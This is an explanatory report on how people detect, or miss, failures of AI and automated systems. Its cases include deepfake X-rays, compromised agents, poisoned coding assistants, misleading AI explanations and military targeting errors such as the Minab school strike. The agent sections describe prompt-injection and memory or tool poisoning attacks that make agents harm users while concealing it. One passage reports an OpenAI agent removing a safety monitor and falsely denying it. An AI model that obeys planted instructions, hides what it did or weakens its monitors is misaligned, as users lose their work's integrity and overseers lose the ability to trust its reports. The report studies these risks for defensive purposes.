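Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise, but only one radiologist's overall accuracy improved. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more altered images afterwards but also rejected more real ones. Their d′ stayed at about 0.4, so they became more suspicious without getting better at telling altered images from real ones.

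The radiologists had no fixed deadline. In the first mixed set, they spent between about 7 and 19 seconds per image, and the two slowest were the least accurate overall. Extra time did little to help people who did not know what to look for or had nothing to compare the image with. The radiologists were asked only whether each image was real, not for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how often radiologists would have made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI.

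People may be worse at detecting fakes when they have no reason to suspect them. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists who examined a mix of real and entirely AI-generated X-rays. When they did not know the study's purpose, only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were fake, they classified an average of 75% correctly, and years of experience made no difference. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of radiologists who noticed fakes without prompting and the second is the share of images classified correctly, which would be about half with guessing alone.

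Hospital radiologists often have more than one image. Zhou and colleagues point out that clinical notes and earlier scans can expose an entirely fake image that doesn't match the patient's history. A targeted change is harder to catch this way because the rest of the anatomy still matches. An earlier scan might reveal a tumour removed from the new image, but it can't show whether a newly added tumour is real.

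### A second source the attacker does not control

The drone's camera, the runway lights and the separate cockpit instruments were useful because the attacker had not changed them. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a drone's reported position is false, and compares it with the camera view. The two match in 95% of normal cases and 5% of attacks. A match then lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.6%, while a mismatch raises it to about 68%. But if the attacker also controls the camera view and always makes it match the reported position, the chance stays at about 10% after a match. The check then takes time without helping the operator detect the attack, and may make the operator feel safer.

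Adding sensors therefore doesn't guarantee detection. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) note that many researchers use redundant sensors to detect attacks on drones, but some attacks can still go unnoticed. Two screens that get their position from the same GPS receiver will agree even when the position is false. The same problem arises when someone asks a hijacked agent to confirm its own destination, or asks a colleague who has seen only the agent's report.

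## Detecting AI agents that have been turned against their users

A pilot who doubts one instrument can check it against another, but someone who asks an AI agent to handle their email or review some code may see only the finished work and the agent's own account of it. An attacker who influences the agent can leave both looking normal.

### How an agent comes to serve someone else

To do its job, an agent must read material other people have written, such as emails, documents, web pages and code. Some of this material may contain instructions aimed at the agent, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) warns that hidden instructions in files and connected services can lead a coding assistant to take harmful actions on a developer's computer. Attackers may also tamper with the information an agent stores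 or the tools it uses.

An agent that has been turned against its user can still appear to do what the user asked. An assistant that screens job applicants will produce a ranked list with reasons, even if it has followed instructions in one applicant's CV to change the ranking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed this in its final reply. Asking the agent what it did is not a sufficient test, because it may give a false answer. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor, and the agent denied this when a user asked, according to The News' *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*.

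Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Are You Sure?* (2026) that delegation also lowers people's suspicion. Someone who gets an unexpected email asking for a password has reason to be wary, but someone who has given an agent a task mainly wants to know whether the task is done. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include ordinary phishing for comparison, so it can't show how much difference delegation makes.

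### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab, where people do realistic work with agents the researchers have compromised. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users with a university degree. Each person did three of nine tasks. Five of the attacks corrupted what the agent perceived, three corrupted what it remembered, and one corrupted how it used a tool. In one task the agent overstated a patient's depression score, and in another it recommended a malicious software package. In a third, it passed on a user's health information while booking a flight.

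Each participant received one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply from the agent, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the output. Answering "yes" or "unsure" counted as perceiving the attack. To count as identifying it, participants also had to describe correctly how it worked.

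Among people who saw only the notice at the start, the perception rate was 8.6% and the identification rate was 2.7%, so people who noticed something could explain it about a third of the time. The 8.6% may overstate how well people detected attacks, because some may have been unsure about an unrelated oddity. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure how often people doubt normal output. The 2.7% may understate detection, because a person can reject an inflated taxi fare without knowing what inflated it. Neither figure measures whether people prevented harm, for instance by refusing to install the package.

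The paper presents both figures as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of tasks. One of its tables lists 85 people (28% of the total) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The average perception rate across all three kinds of warning was 14.1%, but this is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. The 14.1% is based on groups of 183, 60 and 60, but the paper's description of its method gives groups of about 100 each, which would make the average about 18%.

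Li and colleagues mention no time limit. The three tasks took 20 to 25 minutes in total, and the researchers excluded people who finished in less than half the expected time. So people missed most of the attacks even without a deadline, and the study doesn't measure how much worse they would have done with one.

### Who noticed

IT professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants with every kind of warning: 6.8% versus 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% versus 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% versus 26.5% with the alert. When the agent recommended a malicious package, none of the professionals noticed the attack, compared with 8.1% of the others. When it misjudged a job applicant's code, 9.1% of the professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed.

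Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and assume the agent produced it honestly. But the differences and the groups were both small, and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that technical expertise did not visibly protect people.

People's opinions of their own vigilance were no better a guide to whether they would notice attacks. Before the tasks, 75.9% said they often or always double-checked AI output, but they noticed attacks no more often than people who said they checked less (8.3% against 8.2%). People who reported low trust in the agent's output noticed far more attacks than those who reported higher trust (23.2% against 7.0%), but they rated their trust after the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered it. People who had come across AI errors before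 the study, or weren't sure whether they had, also noticed more attacks than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%). Their earlier experience could not have resulted from noticing the attack, but observant people may remember more errors.

The paper also claims that people recognised which tasks were risky but acted no more safely. They rated the attack in the medical task as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. But the paper's sample questionnaire describes the manipulation before asking how severe it is, so the ratings reflect what people thought of an attack once they knew about it. They are weak evidence of how risky the task seemed while people were doing it.

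From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six ways in which people fail to notice an attack:

- They concentrate so hard on the task that they have no attention left for security.
- They check the first few results and trust the rest.
- They overlook risks because the agent is useful.
- They take a security warning as a sign of a trustworthy system.
- They assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
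- They become less careful after good experiences.

The researchers think these patterns reinforce each other until people stop judging the agent for themselves. A single 40-minute session can't establish that sequence, and people don't always know why they missed something.

### Warnings that reassured people

Only 24% of the people shown the notice at the start said they had noticed it. The perception rate was 8.6% with the notice, 20% with the reminder, and 25% with the interrupting alert. The identification rate apparently rose from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

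The alert had a large advantage because it appeared when the output was suspicious. Outside a laboratory, software would first have to detect the attack. Even with the alert, people reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. The paper also doesn't describe how people reacted to false alerts, which would probably outnumber correct ones because attacks are rare.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

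| Task | Noticed with opening notice | Noticed with interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues' explanation is that people can check a letter or a search result quickly, while an itinerary or a set of emails takes more work. They conclude that a warning should interrupt people and make the output easy to verify. This fits the cost-of-checking rule, since an alert gives people a reason to check but doesn't make checking easier. But the evidence is thin. Only about 20 of the 60 people in the alert group did each task, so 40% is about eight people and 15% about three. The researchers also didn't vary how hard checking was within a task. In the email task, the agent deleted the evidence, so some people may have found nothing however hard they looked.

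Warnings also made some people trust the agent more. Among participants who missed the attacks, those who had seen reminders or alerts were more likely to say their trust in AI had risen. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who noticed nothing rated the experience as more pleasant than did those who noticed an attack (4.59 versus 3.96 out of 5). Li and colleagues interpret the high ratings as a sign that people value a useful interruption. But the highest ratings came from people who missed the attacks despite the alert, so it may have reassured them without protecting them.

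More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack in the reminder and alert groups said they would be more cautious in future. The researchers present this as evidence that simulated attacks are good training, but people said this just after learning that an agent had deceived them, and nobody tested whether they later caught more attacks. People who said they checked AI output often were no better at noticing attacks, so a promise to be careful is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

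Watching an agent work doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks on their own and supervised an agent doing eight others, on interfaces designed to manipulate whoever used them. The researchers did not tell them what the study was about. According to Deceptive Patterns, a website about such designs, neither people nor agents resisted every kind of manipulation, and working together created new weaknesses. Supervisors approved the agent's actions by letting a playback continue, so someone who had stopped paying attention counted as agreeing. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell whether a supervisor misjudged an action or didn't judge it at all.

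### Tampered coding assistants

Insecure code can work normally until somebody attacks it, so a programmer who tests only whether it runs won't see the problem. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 30 professional developers were given three programming tasks. Ten had a tool that wrote code from a description, ten had one that completed code as they typed, and ten had no assistant. The researchers had tampered with both tools to make them suggest insecure code, and did not tell the developers.

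The table shows how many developers in each group produced code with each weakness and, in brackets, how many of them did so by accepting a tampered suggestion.

| Weakness | Code-writing tool | Code-completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption method | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
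| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Most developers with the code-writing tool accepted its insecure suggestions, but this did not always make their code worse. Nine out of ten developers without an assistant also wrote an unsafe database query. Averaged over the four weaknesses, 85% of developers with the tool wrote insecure code, compared with 41% of those without an assistant. Tampering may not explain the whole gap, because untampered assistants can also suggest insecure code and the study had no group using one.

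Developers with the code-completion tool accepted fewer tampered suggestions, mostly because they found code elsewhere rather than because they recognised the suggestions as unsafe. Many copied code from websites, so the tool never made its suggestion. Others ignored the tool while typing in code they had already found.

Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had a tool used a secure encryption key. Two of the four with the code-writing tool avoided the unsafe system command, compared with one of the six other developers, but these groups are too small to rank. The interviews are more informative. Most specialists knew about the security problems when asked, but had concentrated on making the code work and had not applied what they knew.

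One specialist said he was too rushed to think about security, and another developer accepted an insecure key after running short of time. Oh and colleagues did not vary the time available, so they can't show whether more time would have helped. One developer decided not to use the tool for the system command because it had stopped her from thinking of other solutions on an earlier task. Her code for the command was secure. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with the medical evidence that people resist wrong advice better when they form their own view first.

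Developers also miss accidental security flaws. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but none produced fully secure code either way, and many did not realise this. A developer who misses an assistant's accidental flaws will probably miss a deliberate one that looks the same.

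Newer coding agents do more of the work, so people have less reason to read each line. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding-agent sessions and found that when people left the coding to the agent, the code introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of code they wrote with the agent. Those ratios imply that shared work introduced flaws at only about 1.2 times the rate of human work. Staying involved may therefore prevent many flaws, although the gap may also arise because people delegate different kinds of projects from those they work on closely.

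*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers say they plan before an agent starts and validate everything it produces. They may well take more care with their own products than participants take in an experiment. But self-reported checking did not predict who noticed the attacks in HAT-Lab, and people who approve many routine agent actions often let a dangerous one through. Planting flaws in experienced developers' own projects would be a better test than asking them about their habits.

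### Explanations that mislead

A compromised agent can also supply convincing reasons for a wrong answer. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people an AI's answers to 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Ten answers were right and had honest explanations, and the other 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

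| Main reason for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People cited the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge could tell the two apart better, mainly because they trusted right answers more, while their trust in wrong answers was about the same. The study measured self-reported trust, so it doesn't show how many people would have acted on a wrong answer. It also can't show how much the misleading explanations increased trust, because every answer came with an explanation.

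Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with an older model, GPT-3, in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. The 1,192 participants rated the truth of statements on a five-point scale, saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their ratings. For news headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40%. Participants had rated the headlines before seeing the verdict, so forming a view first did not fully protect them.

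Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when they did not logically support the verdict. Users can therefore check whether an explanation, if true, would prove the answer right. This test can expose a weak argument, but not a false claim in a logically valid one.

It is less clear whether reflective people are safer. Danry and colleagues found that people who did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception* (2026), a study of 602 people, found that those who were less reflective or knew less about the topic were more vulnerable to deceptive messages. The two studies used different kinds of message, and the first result doesn't rule out an effect of reflection. Feeling knowledgeable may not help, since people in Danry and colleagues' study who rated their own knowledge more highly were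 slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.

An explanation can mislead people even when the AI's recommendation stays the same. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed how much weight the AI appeared to give each piece of information. In one task, people judged whether defendants would reoffend, and the researchers altered the explanations to try to make those judgments harsher on Black defendants and more lenient on white ones. Across the four tasks, such changes could make people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations.

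Each participant saw only 15 cases, one at a time. The bias lay in the difference between groups of cases, so even a careful person would have had little chance of noticing it from any single explanation.

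## AI errors in fast military decisions

Someone who works directly with an AI knows which answers came from it, but in a large organisation an answer may pass through several people before anyone acts on it. The last of them may not know that it came from an AI, and may assume that somebody earlier checked it. Several military cases are documented well enough to trace a wrong output through such a chain and ask who could have stopped it.

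### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The intelligence was false and AI had helped produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources.

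Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells how an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

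CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four sources said the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board. Only one source said the error "almost started a war", and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic dispute.

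The analyst had the best chance of catching the error, because they had both the chatbot's answer and the information about the manifest. Staff at the Pacific command in Hawaii, which had supplied that information, might also have recognised the mistake if they had seen the draft. The officers who received the finished report had much less information. They could have asked for its sources, as somebody eventually did, but nothing in the report gave them a particular reason to.

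The format probably removed that reason. Military decision-makers are used to trusting standard intelligence reports, partly because an analyst normally has to do some work to produce one. An analyst who writes up a finding by hand has to set out the evidence for it and may notice that the evidence is weak. AI can supply the layout and the official tone without that work.

Suppose that 5% of standard reports are wrong, compared with 30% of unchecked chatbot answers about a ship's cargo. An officer who saw the chatbot's answer on a screen would estimate a 30% chance of error, but one who saw the same claim in a standard report would estimate 5%. By the cost-of-checking rule, a check would seem only a sixth as valuable to the second officer, although the claim is no more reliable. The second use of AI only reworded the first answer, but it may also have looked like another stage of review.

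In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford, says bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in intelligence while seeing less of its sources.

Nobody has said publicly how long passed between the report and the check. It was long enough to plan an operation and launch aircraft, so there was probably time to call the analyst. Officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before acting on it, so each person who read the report could reasonably believe that checking was someone else's job.

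### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death tolls differ. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites two other counts: 156 dead, including 120 children, from Amnesty International, and at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, from Iranian state media.

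The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US military's target database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, and a football pitch and painted walls by 2018. 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* reports that the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

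The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the attack, used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that merges more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and coordinate strikes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school entered Maven with its old classification and was among the recommended targets for the first day.

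Several later checks could have caught the error. According to Straight Arrow News, CNN's sources said the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders still approved some strikes based on those records. Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has established whether Central Command used it before the strike. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

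A review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists was optional too, although it had become routine. None of them looked at the Minab site. Central Command had cut its team from ten people to one, and later restored a few posts for the Iran campaign. Bloomberg's sources also said that planners had chosen not to involve the specialists. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the mistake, but mapping the civilians around a target is part of the specialists' job.

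The military created some of the time pressure at Minab itself. The school was a fixed site, the evidence had been available for years, and the United States chose the day of the attack. Surprise had military value because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That was a reason to strike most targets at once, but not to strike every doubtful one. Leaving a single building off a list of 1,000 until someone had looked at a recent image would have done very little harm to the campaign.

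### What is known about AI's part in the strike

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise.

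After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped catch the error, but not that the earlier version malfunctioned. Even a system that works as intended can be dangerous if its users overestimate what it does.

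It is still unclear whether an AI model picked out the school or ranked it highly, or whether Maven passed along an entry that people had already marked as a target. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not show that the school was among them. Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school by itself, as 24ur notes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The later accounts give AI a larger role, though mostly through what people expected of it.

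The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had still not released them by late November 2026. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been all but complete for months. Also in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. A White House spokeswoman responded by dismissing the UN Human Rights Council (quoted in Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

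### The Vincennes, the Patriot and Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. In Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis combat system labelled the airliner as a fighter jet, and the crew believed the label despite contrary data.

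The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found instead that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The fighter label came from an operator in the crew, who had picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and attributed it to the airliner.

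The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and knew that F-14 fighters were operating from the same airport. The investigators thought that, under stress, the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The interface made this easier because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless.

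Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes a recent case in which, as with the Vincennes, someone nearby understood the situation better than the people with the weapons. The cruiser's strike group had spent hours fending off drones and missiles in the Red Sea when a legal officer elsewhere in the group saw friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming cruise missile. The warning spread through command channels while the ship could still fire.

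Automation played a larger part in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery destroyed a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In the first case, the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no answer to their identification signal and lacked the communications equipment for a wider view of air traffic. The British inquiry also criticised the software's criteria as too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

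The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the campaign involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system misclassified one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would produce about as many false targets as real ones.

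People still readily suspect the Patriot missile system. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery for a 2026 friendly-fire incident in Kuwait, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible.

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a human who correctly distrusted a warning system. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer was on duty when a satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He had minutes to advise his superiors, and he judged the alarm false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered it.

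Petrov later explained that he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and that he had doubts about the new system. The first reason is a strong one. Suppose a real attack would start with so few missiles one time in 100, while a malfunction would show so few half the time. Seeing only five would then multiply the odds of a malfunction over an attack by 50.

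Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted ambiguous data in light of what they expected. Petrov expected any attack to be massive, while the crew expected an attack to be under way already. Petrov's expectation happened to lead him to the right answer, but the same reasoning would have failed against a small first strike. He also had evidence from sources other than the satellites.

### How much automation bias explains

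To judge whether these cases show automation bias, it helps to know what evidence existed and whether it reached the people deciding.

| Case | Time to catch the error | Evidence against the output | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Not public, but enough to launch aircraft | Information about the manifest | The analyst, and later the officials who checked |
| Minab, 2026 | Years to correct the record, minutes for much of the list work | Satellite images, the 2019 note, warnings on old records | Analysts had the images and note; commanders had warnings |
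| Vincennes, 1988 | Under four minutes for the captain | Rising altitude | The crew, on their own displays |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | A wider picture of air traffic | Other units, not the battery |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Few missiles, no radar confirmation | Petrov |

Keating calls the Chinese ship incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but not of the officers who prepared the boarding. They seem not to have known that a machine had produced the finding, and trusted it as an ordinary intelligence report.

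In the Minab case, the term fits the staff who relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence. In CNN's account, the commanders did the opposite and went ahead despite automated or recorded warnings. Both accounts can be true of different people. But the original error was a failure to update a database, and making everyone more sceptical of AI would not have added the 2019 note to it.

If the Navy's investigation was right, the Vincennes is a poor example of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to believe the machine's altitude data. The Patriot case fits best, since the operators accepted a wrong classification from a system they had learned to trust. But they had no good second source, and their training and the system's design had left them little to do but agree. A person who follows a machine because nothing else is available may be making the best choice they can.

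Keating also describes automation bias as the pattern in which total errors fall while the share due to humans rises. But that pattern can occur without bias. If machines cause 80 errors and people cause 20, the human share is 20%. If better machines cause 10 errors and people still cause 20, the human share rises to 67%, although nobody has become more trusting or less careful.

### Whether human approval amounts to control

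The US military answers concerns about AI targeting by saying that people make the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. He thinks what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

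The military has reasons for wanting speed besides hitting more targets. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Software that processes all of it could spot a civilian site that an overworked analyst would miss. Admiral Brad Cooper, the current commander, said AI helps leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Against a mobile missile launcher or an incoming missile, both slow and wrong decisions can get people killed.

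Critics reply that approval can become a formality. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that people will simply rely on the machine's output. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets that reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time. If reviewers approve everything, all those errors get through. Witnesses made a similar argument to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

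Experiments support part of this concern. People playing drone operators often gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed, and deadlines left people less time to find the right answer themselves. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. That rate does not prove that nobody checked the targets, because many people can review targets at once and can start before the campaign does.

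Reviewing each of those 2,000 targets for 30 minutes would take 1,000 hours. To finish in the same 96 hours, a military would need about ten people working at any one time, or roughly 30 people in total if they worked eight-hour shifts. Careful review is therefore possible at this pace if a military is willing to assign enough people. One specialist working without a break would review fewer than 200 targets. The cuts to the civilian-harm team may have limited human control more than the speed of the software did.

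Crootof agrees that a human in the loop is not a solution by itself, but she blames the Pentagon's decision-making process rather than AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the programme that Maven grew from, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Both views place responsibility on the organisation, which decides how much time, staff and information a reviewer gets. Deptula's distinction between supporting and controlling leaves out these resources, and without them an officer with full authority to refuse a strike may have no way of knowing that they should.

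A better test of control would be how often reviewers reject wrong targets and how often they reject right ones. Public accounts of the Iran campaign do not include these rates. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

The same dispute extends to nuclear weapons. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that such commitments overshadow the risk that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Stanley praises Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems with a single display. That saves time, but Petrov could doubt the satellites partly because the radar reports reached him separately.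 Software that merged the two sources into one assessment might hide the disagreement from an officer in his position.

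## What helps people catch AI failures in time

Designers and trainers have tried to help people catch AI failures by making them think before they accept an answer, telling them how much to trust the system, letting them practise with it, and making its answers quicker to check. A good remedy lowers over-reliance without raising under-reliance enough to cancel the benefit, and it fits into the time available. Many studies report only over-reliance, so they can't show whether people got better at spotting errors or just became more sceptical.

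### Answering before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such features in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people online photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

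Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These last three groups did about equally well, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice straight away | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
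| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Followed the AI when it was right (calculated) | – | 72% | 67% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the averages, since the AI was wrong on one question in four. It implies that d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forced reflection seems to have made people somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more sceptical. But they also rejected more right advice, which nearly cancelled out the benefit, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Forced reflection also undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice, judging by people without an AI, who chose correctly on 49% of the same questions. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

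Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mostly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but the evidence that it helps them more than others is weak. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first increase was statistically clear. On the choice of which ingredient to remove, however, the higher-scoring half gained 21 points and the rest gained 17. The higher-scoring half liked and trusted the forced versions less, so a company that chose its design from user ratings might reject the one that helped.

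Answering before seeing the AI's advice also slows people down. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, people under time pressure followed bad advice less often when they answered first, but they took 14 to 17 seconds longer per puzzle. In the second experiment, this meant they earned about 23% fewer points per minute. The delay may be worthwhile when a wrong answer does lasting harm, but not when untreated cases are piling up. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to reflect only when it will improve the decision, but this requires software that can predict when it will.

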